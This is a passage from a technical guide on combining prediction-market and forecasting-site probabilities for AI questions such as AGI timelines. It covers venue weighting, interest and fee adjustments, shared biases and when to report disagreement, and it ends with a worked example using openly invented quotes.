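new w₁ = w₁ − η(p − y)(L₁ − L₂),

where p is the pooled probability, y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, L₁ and L₂ are the venues' log-odds, and η controls the speed of learning. If the venues say 30% and 80%, their equal-weight pool is 56.7%. If the event then happens and η is 0.05, the first venue's weight falls from 50% to 45%. In the merged market of Kelly bettors described earlier, the same event would cut it to 27%, which is a large change to make on the basis of one outcome.

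Over T questions, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a multiple of √T log T. The average excess per question therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly: going from 100 questions to 10,000 lowers the bound on that average only fivefold. The guarantee also requires venues to be roughly calibrated. Otherwise, a venue that gives almost no chance to something that then happens can add more to the pool's loss than later questions can offset. Since AI contracts may resolve only a few dozen times a year, and often in clusters, the weights would stay close to equal for years.

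### Real money and play money

There is little matched data on individual venues, so one option is to weight them by type. Many people assume that traders are more careful when they risk real money, which would justify giving Kalshi and Polymarket more weight than Manifold. The football study tested this assumption by comparing TradeSports, where traders bet an average of $7,530 per game, with NewsFutures, where about 100 people per game traded play money and the richest players could bid for small prizes.

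The researchers compared the last trades before noon on each game day. The average squared errors were almost identical, at 0.219 for real money and 0.218 for play money. The paired standard error was about 0.003, so the researchers would probably have detected an advantage of 0.008 for either market. Both markets ranked near the top of a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters.

Play-money markets may do unusually well on football. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) describes a later study by Rosenbloom and Notz that also found no significant difference in accuracy between play-money and real-money markets for North American team sports. But real-money markets were significantly more accurate at predicting the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics.

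One explanation is that anyone can look up bookmakers' odds on a football game, so play-money traders can copy them. When there are no public odds, people with better information trade where they can earn money from it. By this reasoning, Manifold should do best on AI questions that Kalshi or Polymarket also lists and worst on questions that only Manifold lists. Its price adds the least to a combined estimate on the questions where it should do best.

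Gruca and colleagues' test does not support a general advantage for real money. They compared box-office revenue forecasts for 19 films from the Iowa Electronic Market, which uses real money, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which uses play money. The average error was about 41% for real money and 31% for play money, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is weak because all the traders in nine of the real-money markets were students with accounts of $5 or $10.

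There is also little support for the opposite theory, that play money works well because successful forecasters become rich and gain influence. If it were true, the Hollywood Stock Exchange should have improved as wealth moved to its better traders, but Gruca and colleagues found no significant improvement across more than 500 films from 1999 to 2002.

In the newest comparison, from Hypermind, its play-money markets had an average Brier score of 0.119 over twelve years, better than the 0.151 for Kalshi and 0.155 for Polymarket on the same mix of topics. But 39% of Hypermind's markets had three or more outcomes, and each outcome is scored separately. An uninformed forecast of 10% for each of ten outcomes scores 0.09 on that measure, compared with 0.25 for an uninformed forecast on a two-outcome question. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three venues are in the same range, and says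 that data for a conclusive comparison are not available.

Crane and Strumpf make the strongest recent case for financial incentives, using anonymized trades from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of volume, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of where they lived. In 2016 on PredictIt, which had an $850 limit, bets followed party registration more closely. Crane and Strumpf argue that prices are accurate when people trading for profit have enough money to set them.

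This explains how a market with unrepresentative traders can be accurate, but the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from that single election. Clinton and Huang, who counted all political markets, ranked PredictIt above Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf also report an exception that matters for thinly traded AI contracts. Real money did not help much in 24 races for the House of Representatives that together attracted less than $250,000, where Kalshi scored 0.241, worse than a poll-based model's 0.192.

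Yang's finding that Manifold's bias has the opposite sign comes from different questions, so it isn't a reason to give Manifold less weight either. Manifold's thin markets and possible copying of other venues are better reasons to reduce its weight than its currency is.

### Markets and scored forecasts

The evidence is better for comparing markets with sites such as Metaculus, because researchers have randomly assigned people to the two methods. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Some traded in a market, while others entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores.

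The market beat a simple average of the entered probabilities in both seasons. But team forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

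Dana and colleagues removed another difference by getting both numbers from the same people. Each of 535 traders in a play-money market had to state a probability before placing an order. The researchers then improved their average of these stated probabilities one step at a time.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
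| Also weighted by each person's record | 0.109 |
| Also extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of market price and final belief figure | 0.105 |

The final belief figure was not significantly better than the price (p = 0.15), but the average of the two was (p = 0.004). Extremizing improved the beliefs but not the prices, which supports leaving venue prices unextremized.

The Metaculus Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts but does not weight forecasters by track record or extremize the result. It is therefore closer to the second row, which did worse than the market, than to the fourth. The full algorithm's success is not a reason to expect the Community Prediction to beat an exchange.

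The table also shows how much track-record weighting can help with hundreds of forecasters to choose from. The algorithm raised each person's accuracy weight to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. Venues are unlikely to differ that much, because each one already averages many people's forecasts.

The time left until resolution matters more than the kind of incentive. Dana and colleagues estimated how the difference in accuracy between market prices and stated beliefs varied with the spread and the months to resolution. Based on their figures, with a 5-cent spread, beliefs were more accurate until about 2.3 months before resolution, when prices became more accurate. Wider spreads also favoured beliefs.

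Lockup alone does not explain the poor early prices. Dana and colleagues split the score into calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. In the first half of a question's life, beliefs scored about 0.02 better than prices, and more than four-fifths of that gap came from discrimination. Correcting a long-dated price for interest and bias would therefore leave most of the gap.

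*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theoretical objection to such weighting. If a poll regularly beat a market, someone could make money by trading on the poll, and the market price would soon reflect the poll's information. But on a four-year AI contract, having money tied up for so long may deter anyone from making that trade.

For an AI contract that resolves more than two or three months from now, a reasonable default is to give half the weight to the exchanges combined and half to Metaculus, as long as enough people have updated their Metaculus forecasts recently. In the last few weeks before resolution, the exchanges should get more than half. The questions in Dana and colleagues' study stayed open for 102 days on average, so the results are weaker evidence about contracts that run for years.

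### Accuracy on AI questions

The closest thing to a track record by venue for AI questions comes from Brier.fyi, a project by the developer wasabipesto that compares Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Servan-Schreiber reports that, in its data, Polymarket scored 0.103 on science, technology and health questions and Kalshi scored 0.192.

The score gap of 0.089 is a weak basis for preferring Polymarket. The percentages in the report imply about 28 Polymarket markets and 37 Kalshi markets. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap is just within the range that chance could explain. The venues also had different questions, many of which were probably not about AI. An analyst could build a usable record by comparing two venues' scores on each AI question they share.

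Some analysts have set weights by judgment instead. The research group Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted various forecasts of transformative or general AI, most of them from 2022. Among forecasts based on judgment, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, got a weight of 40% and Metaculus 23%. The writers Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky got 17% and 12%, and a survey of AI researchers got 8%.

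The five sources put the chance of such AI by 2030 at between 12% and 29%. A logarithmic pool gives about 24% with the staff's weights and 21% with equal weights, so weighting the sources by trustworthiness raised the result by only three points. Epoch AI said it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users are on long-term AI questions.

### Errors that every venue shares

Weighting can reduce errors that differ between venues, but it cannot remove an error they have in common. Suppose each venue's log-odds are too low by the same amount b. For any weights that add up to 1, the logarithmic pool is

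Σwᵢ(Lᵢ − b) = ΣwᵢLᵢ − b,

so it is also too low by b. If three venues give 5%, 8% and 10% and the right probability is 30%, no set of positive weights in any of the usual pools can give more than 10%.

Dana and colleagues found that, early on, both the prices and the stated beliefs for their geopolitical questions were too high. Events that the market put between 41% and 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. Averaging prices with stated beliefs helped in other ways, but it could not remove a bias that affected both about equally.

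Forecasts of AI progress may share an error in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's review also covered five quantitative models, which gave a 1% to 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030. All ten estimates, from models, surveyed researchers, individual writers and forecasting sites, were below 30%. By spring 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 at 44%.

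The comparison is loose, because an announcement is a different event and the later price may be wrong. But if 44% is closer to the truth for the earlier question too, every kind of forecaster gave too low a probability, and no weighting would have produced the right answer. The sources also overlapped. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, and Cotra's personal forecast was an update of one of the five models.

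Forecasters' methods may have become more alike since then, if people on every venue now consult the same few language models. To correct a shared error, an analyst needs evidence from outside the pool. For example, the analyst can compare past prices with outcomes for AI questions across all venues, estimate a common shift in log-odds, and shrink it heavily toward zero because the questions are few and related. If 50 resolved AI questions had an average price of 20% but 30% of them happened, the shift before shrinking would be about 0.54, which would move a pooled probability of 10% to 16%. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in ten. But if a handful of model releases decided most of the 50, the gap could easily be luck.

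## When to report the disagreement instead of an average

If two venues price an AI event at 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 50%, the same as if both venues had priced it at 50%. But prices that far apart mean that one venue has made a large error, the two groups of traders know very different things, or the contracts describe different events. A client who receives only the average can't tell which.

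### The arguments for and against one number

Someone who has to act usually needs a single probability. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical statistics, points out that a larger model often needs one input distribution, and running it separately for every expert can give the decision maker too many scenarios. A company whose plans depend on twelve AI events, with two probabilities for each, would have 4,096 combinations to consider.

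Averages also score better than the typical source. If p̄ is the linear pool and y is the outcome (1 or 0), then

Σwᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Σwᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The left side is the sources' average Brier score, and the last term measures how far apart they are. Venues at 10% and 90% have an average score of 0.41 whichever way the question resolves, while their pooled probability of 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar advantage in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-run questions) made forecasts about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Both comparisons are with a typical source, so someone who knows which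 source is better may have no reason to average.

The best-known objection to averaging is in David Keith's 1996 essay *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, which argued that the share of experts who hold a view need not match the chance that the view is correct. Experts who disagree may have different theories of how the world works, and the average of their estimates may not follow from any of those theories. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, likewise suggests that large differences can reveal distinct schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse the consequences of each one separately.

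*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows an extreme case of disagreement. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The linear pool of these numbers is 10% and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%, so the choice of formula changes the answer sixfold. Anyone who publishes either average should publish the two original numbers beside it.

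Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating expert judgment as an easy alternative to doing the needed science. Averaging two prices without finding out why they differ is a similar shortcut. For AI contracts, finding out may take no more than an hour of reading the resolution rules.

An analyst can also report a range of probabilities without choosing a point in it. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, which Peter Walley set out in 1991, the lower end is the highest price at which a person would buy a bet on the event, and the upper end is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts answer yes-or-no questions with probability bounds.

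Reporting a range is honest when the analyst can't defend any particular weights, but it may not settle a decision. Someone who would act on a 20% risk can't tell from "10% to 40%" whether to act without a further rule, such as judging each option by its worst case. The least reliable source can also set one end of the range. One stale price of 2% would widen this range to "2% to 40%".

### When the average is enough

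Suppose a company can pay C for a precaution that prevents a loss of L if an event happens. At probability p, the precaution gains pL − C on average, so it is worth buying when p exceeds C/L. If w is the chance that the first venue has the right probability and 1 − w is the chance that the second does, the expected gain is

w(p₁L − C) + (1 − w)(p₂L − C) = (wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂)L − C.

The choice depends on the venues' prices only through their weighted average, the linear pool. With equal weights, prices of 10% and 90% therefore lead to the same choice as two prices of 50%, whatever the values of C and L.

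This holds only for one event at a time. Suppose one venue puts each of two otherwise unrelated events at 10%, the other puts each at 90%, and the same venue is right about both, with each venue equally likely to be the right one. The chance that both events happen is then (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 41%. If both venues had put each event at 50%, it would be 25%.

The result also depends on trusting the weights. Suppose the precaution costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000, so the threshold is 20%, and the venues are at 10% and 40%. Equal weights give 25%, and the company should buy. For a threshold t, the weight on the lower venue at which the decision flips is

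w* = (p₂ − t)/(p₂ − p₁),

or two-thirds here. If a sensible person could give the lower venue more than two-thirds of the weight, the analyst should show the company both prices.

The gap also matters when the company can find out more before it decides. With equal weights, it would buy the precaution for $20,000, because its expected loss without it is $25,000. If it could first learn which venue was right, it would still buy the precaution at 40%, but at 10% it would skip it and accept an expected loss of $10,000. Its average cost would fall from $20,000 to $15,000, so the information is worth up to $5,000. If both venues had been at 25%, learning which one to trust would be worth nothing.

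Readers with different stakes can all use the same pooled number if they trust its weights. When the weights are doubtful, the analyst would have to work out w* for every reader's threshold, so it is easier to publish each venue's price and let readers calculate w* themselves. Readers may also care about different events. An investor might want the chance that OpenAI announces AGI, while an employer might want the chance that AI can do most office work.

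### Testing a gap that lasts

The first step is to check whether trading costs and the lockup of traders' money could explain the whole gap. Suppose Kalshi prices a three-year AI contract at 40 cents and Polymarket prices an identical one at 50, and buying either side costs 2 cents above the midpoint on both venues. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and Kalshi pays 3.5% interest while Polymarket pays none, the Kalshi quotes are consistent with beliefs from 37.1% to 42.6% and the Polymarket quotes with beliefs from 41.5% to 58.5%. A shared belief of 42% fits both, so the 10-point gap is not evidence of disagreement. The analyst can report one number, and 42% is a better choice than the 45% average.

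If the ranges don't overlap, the next relevant piece of news can help explain the gap. Suppose two venues are at 20% and 35% when a model release doubles the odds of the event. If both react fully, they move to 33% and 52%. The gap grows from 15 points to 19 but stays at 0.77 in log-odds, so the analyst should use log-odds to measure whether it persists. A gap that persists in log-odds probably comes from a steady bias or a difference in beliefs, and the analyst should then compare kinds of venue.

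If the lower price is still at 20% a day later, it may be stale, in which case the analyst should drop it until trading resumes. The contracts may also differ in a way nobody noticed. For example, a new Google model could raise the chance that some developer reaches AGI without raising the chance that OpenAI announces it. In that case, the two prices belong in separate reports. If the gap closes, one venue was slow to update, and the analyst can average the new prices.

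An analyst can check past gaps to see whether the disagreement depends on the type of venue. Suppose Metaculus forecasts were higher than the exchanges' prices on nine of ten unrelated AI questions. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about 2% of the time, so the cause would probably be something the exchanges share, such as their traders or the use of real money. The analyst should then report the exchanges' average and the Metaculus forecast beside the pooled number.

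If one exchange differs from every other source, including the other exchanges, an analyst should recheck its rules and order book and drop it only after finding a specific defect. Highly correlated sources add little accuracy, as *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* also notes, so dropping one of two near-identical exchanges does little harm. Dropping the only dissenting exchange, however, could remove the best information in the pool.

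Finally, the analyst should check whether the decision changes within the range of reasonable weights. If two venues price the event at 10% and 40%, raising the weight on the higher price from one-quarter to three-quarters raises the pooled probability from 17.5% to 32.5%. A client with a 50% threshold would make the same decision across that range, so the average is enough. For a client with a 20% threshold, the decision depends on the weight, so the analyst should report the two prices separately, along with the weight at which the decision changes.

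### Whether disagreement predicts error

Studies of professional forecasters suggest that the size of the gap between prices is a poor guide to how reliable their average is. In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the spread of US forecasters' predictions with the uncertainty those forecasters stated. The two were only loosely related, and the spread tended to understate the uncertainty. In 2010, Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy found little support for using disagreement about inflation as a substitute for uncertainty.

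Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained in the same year why the link is unreliable. Part of each forecaster's error is individual, and part comes from shocks that surprise everyone. Disagreement reflects only the individual part. If the shared error has a typical size of σ_c and the individual errors σ_i, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

√(σ_c² + σ_i²/n).

Suppose the shared error is 10 points and two venues each have an individual error of 3 points. Their prices will typically differ by 4.2 points, and the average will typically be off by 10.2. If the individual errors double, the typical gap doubles, but the error of the average rises only to 10.9. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty when conditions are stable and the horizon is short, but neither is true of questions about AGI.

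In the 2022 tournament, the gap between the groups' forecasts on AI questions did not indicate how large their errors were. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.1 | 0.98 |
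| Score on MMLU (knowledge test) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 17.8 | 1.46 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 23.4 | 1.12 |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 6.3 | 1.39 |

The two groups' forecasts were closest in percentage points on the Olympiad, the result that surprised them most. The gaps between their forecasts in log-odds have no clear relation to the size of the surprise. Four questions can't establish a rule, but they show that two groups' forecasts can be a few points apart and both be far too low.

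A wide gap between venues' prices is a good reason to investigate, but close agreement doesn't justify publishing a narrow error range.

### Disagreement about when AGI will arrive

A dashboard that collects AGI forecasts from several venues can make differences in definition look like disagreement. The table converts four forecasts from 2026 to a common deadline, the end of 2029.

| Question | Published figure | Chance by end of 2029 |
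|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027, upper quartile November 2029 | Just over 75% |
| Metaculus: first general AI | Lower quartile March 2028, median November 2030 | About 42% |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | 44% | 44% |
| Manifold: AI passes a demanding Turing test | Average year 2046 | At most about 15% |

The first two rows come from Metaculus, where each question had at least 1,800 forecasters. The medians are more than three years apart because the second question uses a harder test, which includes robotic abilities, so the same person could give both answers without contradiction.

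The Kalshi price, from Solflare, is two points from the second Metaculus figure, but this may be a coincidence. OpenAI could announce AGI without passing the Metaculus test, or pass the test without announcing AGI.

The Manifold figure needs the most care. Manifold's *AGI When?* asks what year an AI will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, where judges do their best to tell it from a human. The headline year is a probability-weighted average, although the market's creator wanted it to show the median. Traders also treat the last option, 2049, as "2049 or later". If q is the probability that the year is 2029 or earlier, the average can be at most 2029q + 2049(1 − q), so an average of 2046 means q is at most 15%.

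One market's headline showed an average year of 2031, but a user noticed that the options from 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. A dashboard that showed this average beside a Metaculus median would have shown a gap of at least two years even if both forecasts had the same distribution.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the test itself. Commenters on the Manifold market point out that nobody seems to have scheduled suitable tests, and that developers may never train an AI to lie well enough to pass. A trader could therefore expect very capable AI by 2030 and still bet on a late year.

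The gap between the two venues has also changed direction. An earlier comparison, *Forecasting AGI*, reported even odds of AGI before 2028 on Manifold and before mid-2030 on Metaculus. Manifold users expected AGI sooner at that time, so greater scepticism on Manifold would not explain the later gap well.

The four figures in the table average 44%, with Manifold at its 15% limit. That would be the right answer only for a reader equally likely to mean any of the four events by "AGI". Everyone else needs the row that matches their question.

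### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

The 2022 tournament is a better example of real disagreement, because the two groups answered the same questions at the same time. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar gives both groups' forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| By | Superforecasters | All experts | Gap in log-odds |
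|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.1 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 1.2 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 0.6 |

The superforecasters and experts disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it ever would. On a separate question about "advanced AI", the superforecasters' median year was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The samples were small, with 12 to 15 experts and 27 to 32 superforecasters on the AGI question.

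Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts only at long range, which fits this explanation. Traders in a ten-year AI contract face a similar lack of feedback, although they can still lose money if the price moves against them.

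Wording also had a large effect. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance that it would arrive by 2070, lower than the chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The survey was unpaid and had more respondents, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

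Past accuracy helps little in choosing weights for the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions, and that this accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. An analyst who looked only at AI would favour the experts. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 79% after the Olympiad result alone (8.6/(8.6 + 2.3)). With the domain experts' figure of 46% for AGI by 2050, the new weights would raise the pooled probability from 33% to 41%. One surprising result is a weak basis for such a shift, but 33% to 41% is a fair range to report.

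By 2026, the two groups were much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

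These dates are conditional, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Superforecasters give the same 40% chance by 2047. The experts' unconditional median is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That year is about 2057, interpolating between their conditional median of 2050 and upper quartile of 2065. A dashboard that listed 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not would give a date about seven years too early.

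The definition and the participants changed between the two studies, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how far opinions moved. A better measure comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's expected impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months.

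Superforecasters now give higher probabilities than experts on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 70%, and the median expert put it at 62%. Such an event must kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. An analyst who still corrects for "cautious superforecasters" based on the 2022 results could be adjusting in the wrong direction.

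### What to put in the report

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving the combined forecast together with the range of opinion. In its example, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation of human work would be feasible by 2048, while the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%. With only three or four venues, the report can list every number instead of summarizing the range.

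An entry for an invented contract, on whether a lab will release a certain model by June, might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 29% |
| Exchanges | Kalshi 18%, Polymarket 24% (midpoints, 4 December, 15:00 UTC) |
| Metaculus | 37% (same time, 31 of 90 forecasts updated in the past month) |
| Weights | Half to Metaculus, half to the average of the exchanges |
| Range under other weights | 25% to 33%, with between one-quarter and three-quarters on Metaculus |
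| Suspected cause of the gap | Metaculus was higher on nine of ten earlier matched questions; the terms are the same |
| Effect on the decision | The client acts at 30%, which requires a weight above 56% on Metaculus |

The last row is the most useful for this client because 29% is just below the threshold, and a small change in the weights would reverse the decision. The range "25% to 33%" needs its label because readers could otherwise mistake it for a confidence interval. It reflects only the choice of weights, and an error that all three venues share could put the right probability well outside it.

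Forecasts made at different times can differ even when nothing dramatic has happened in between. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030 in a version from November 2026 or later. That is almost seven months sooner than the November 2030 median in the table of AGI forecasts, which came from earlier in the year. Someone comparing the two figures without their dates could mistake the change for a disagreement between sources.

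When prices seem to differ because traders disagree about some other event, probabilities conditional on that event are more useful than a pooled probability. In the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Assuming progress is either slow or rapid, a reader who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would get 1.8%, and one who thinks it has a 60% chance would get 3.4%. Both readers can see that they disagree about the speed of progress, and each can update when new evidence about it arrives.

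## A full calculation for one AI question

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. On Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* The question's 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% in autumn 2025. At about the same time, two Manifold markets on the bet were at 52% and 55%, according to the page for a third Manifold market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*

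The bet is useful for comparing venues because one organisation decides who won. A third market on the bet, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, resolves Yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won. Even so, the gap of 30 points or more may come from different ideas about how hard the test will be. On another Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was 10 May 2029 and the upper quartile was October 2033. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 54% chance that an AI passes by the end of 2029, which is close to Manifold's prices for the bet.

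Weighting the 85%, 52% and 55% equally gives 64% but counts Manifold twice. Averaging the two Manifold prices first gives 69%.

Neither venue uses real money, so the bet can't illustrate every step. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2029 does trade for real money, and Solflare listed it at 44%. The nearest Manifold question, *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, stood six points higher, at 50%, but it had only about ten traders. It also concerns a different event, since it requires a publicly demonstrated system that matches human experts in at least five fields.

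### The quotes

The prices and trading figures below are invented, but the interest and fee terms are those the exchanges publish. Suppose four venues run markets on whether any AI will pass a particular Turing test by 31 December 2029. All four use the same rules, and a foundation's announcement decides the outcome. An analyst reads the quotes within five minutes of each other on 4 December 2026, about three years before the deadline.

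| Venue | Probability | Bid and ask | Activity | Interest on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 34% | 33 and 35 cents | 40,000 contracts in the past week | None |
| Kalshi | 40% | 39 and 41 cents | 10,000 contracts in the past week | 3.50% |
| Manifold | 46% | Automated market maker | 80 traders | None |
| Metaculus | 58% | None | 120 forecasters, 45 with updates in the past month | No stake |

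Both spreads are narrow, so the midpoints are usable. Suppose also that the order books are deep enough that a trade of a few hundred dollars would not move either exchange's price by 5 cents, and that the past day's prices show no unexplained jump.

### Lost interest and trading costs

If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, Polymarket's 34% price is consistent with any belief from 25.8% to 38.2%. Kalshi pays interest, which reduces the lost return to about 0.5% a year, so its 40% price is consistent with beliefs from 39.1% to 40.6%. These ranges don't overlap, but they leave out spreads and fees. Including those widens the ranges to 23.6% to 40.4% for Polymarket's quotes and 36.4% to 43.3% for Kalshi's. Someone who believed the probability was 38% would have no reason to trade on either exchange, so the six-point gap between the prices is not evidence of disagreement.

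That conclusion depends on Polymarket's interest terms. If Polymarket extended its 4.00% holding reward to this contract, traders would earn the full outside return on their positions, and the lockup range would narrow to a single value, 34%. With spreads and fees included, Polymarket's quotes would fit beliefs from 32.1% to 35.9%. That range is entirely below Kalshi's, so the same two prices would be evidence that traders on the two exchanges disagree.

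Kalshi's range may also be too narrow, because Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. A trader with a smaller balance gives up the full 4% a year, so Kalshi's quotes are consistent with that trader holding any belief from 29.5% to 48.0%. If small accounts set the price, Kalshi's 40% is about as imprecise as Polymarket's 34%.

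A change in the interest rate would also move the range. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* gives the original rate as 4.05%. At that rate, traders who could earn 4% elsewhere would lose nothing by waiting.

Pooling requires one number from each exchange. The midpoints of the lockup ranges are 32.0% for Polymarket and 39.8% for Kalshi. Using them instead of the quoted prices would lower an equal-weight average of the four venues from 44.5% to 44.0%. The outside return is a guess, so the rest of the calculation uses the quoted prices.

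Lost interest is unlikely to explain the gap between the exchanges and Metaculus. If traders believed the probability was 58%, they would have to be giving up returns of about 19.5% a year elsewhere to explain Polymarket's midpoint. To explain Kalshi's price, they would have to be giving up about 13% a year on top of the interest they receive. Someone who expects AI companies' shares to rise sharply might demand that much, but most traders probably don't.

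### Whether to correct for bias

No bias correction is justified here, because none of the fitted slopes comes from AI questions. The closest match, the slope of about 1.08 for technology contracts on Polymarket, would lower 34% only to 32.8%.

Bartlett and O'Hara found a larger effect, the overpricing of contracts about a single company or person, but it fits this question less well because any developer's AI could pass the test. The case for applying half of that correction would be stronger if the question were whether one named company would announce AGI. Applying half of it to all four venues would lower their average to 40.2%.

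Yang's separate estimates for each venue would change Metaculus's 58% to 47% and Manifold's 46% to 55%, making Manifold's forecast the higher one. These estimates come from different questions on each venue.

### Pooling the numbers

Each row of the table changes the calculation in the way named and leaves everything else as it was.

| Calculation | Result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Four venues, equal weights, linear pool | 44.5% | |
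| Logarithmic pool instead | 44.4% | −0.1 |
| Technology slope of 1.08 on every venue | 44.1% | −0.4 |
| Midpoints of the lockup ranges for the exchanges | 44.0% | −0.5 |
| Median instead | 43.0% | −1.5 |
| Manifold left out | 44.0% | −0.5 |
| Metaculus left out | 40.0% | −4.5 |
| Half to the exchanges, half to Metaculus | 47.5% | +3.0 |
| Exchanges only, equal weights | 37.0% | −7.5 |
| Exchanges only, weighted 4 to 1 by volume | 35.2% | −9.3 |

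Switching between the linear and logarithmic pools changes the answer by a tenth of a percentage point, while replacing equal weights with volume weights changes it by nine points, so an analyst's time is better spent on the weights. The choice of pool matters more for the Kurzweil bet, where the prices are further apart and one is closer to 100%. The linear pool for that bet is 69% and the logarithmic pool is 72%.

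Volume weights are the hardest to defend, because they leave out Manifold and Metaculus. The choice between 44.5% and 47.5% is closer. Both estimates give the exchanges half the weight, but the 44.5% estimate divides the other half between Metaculus and Manifold, while the 47.5% estimate gives it all to Metaculus. The experiments with scored forecasts support the 47.5% weighting, but only for geopolitical questions. Without a record of matched AI questions, equal weights are a reasonable choice.

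### Applying the tests for disagreement

Trading costs and forgone interest can explain the gap between the two exchanges, but probably not the gap between the exchanges and Metaculus. The exchanges average 37%, which is 21 points (0.85 in log-odds) below the Metaculus forecast.

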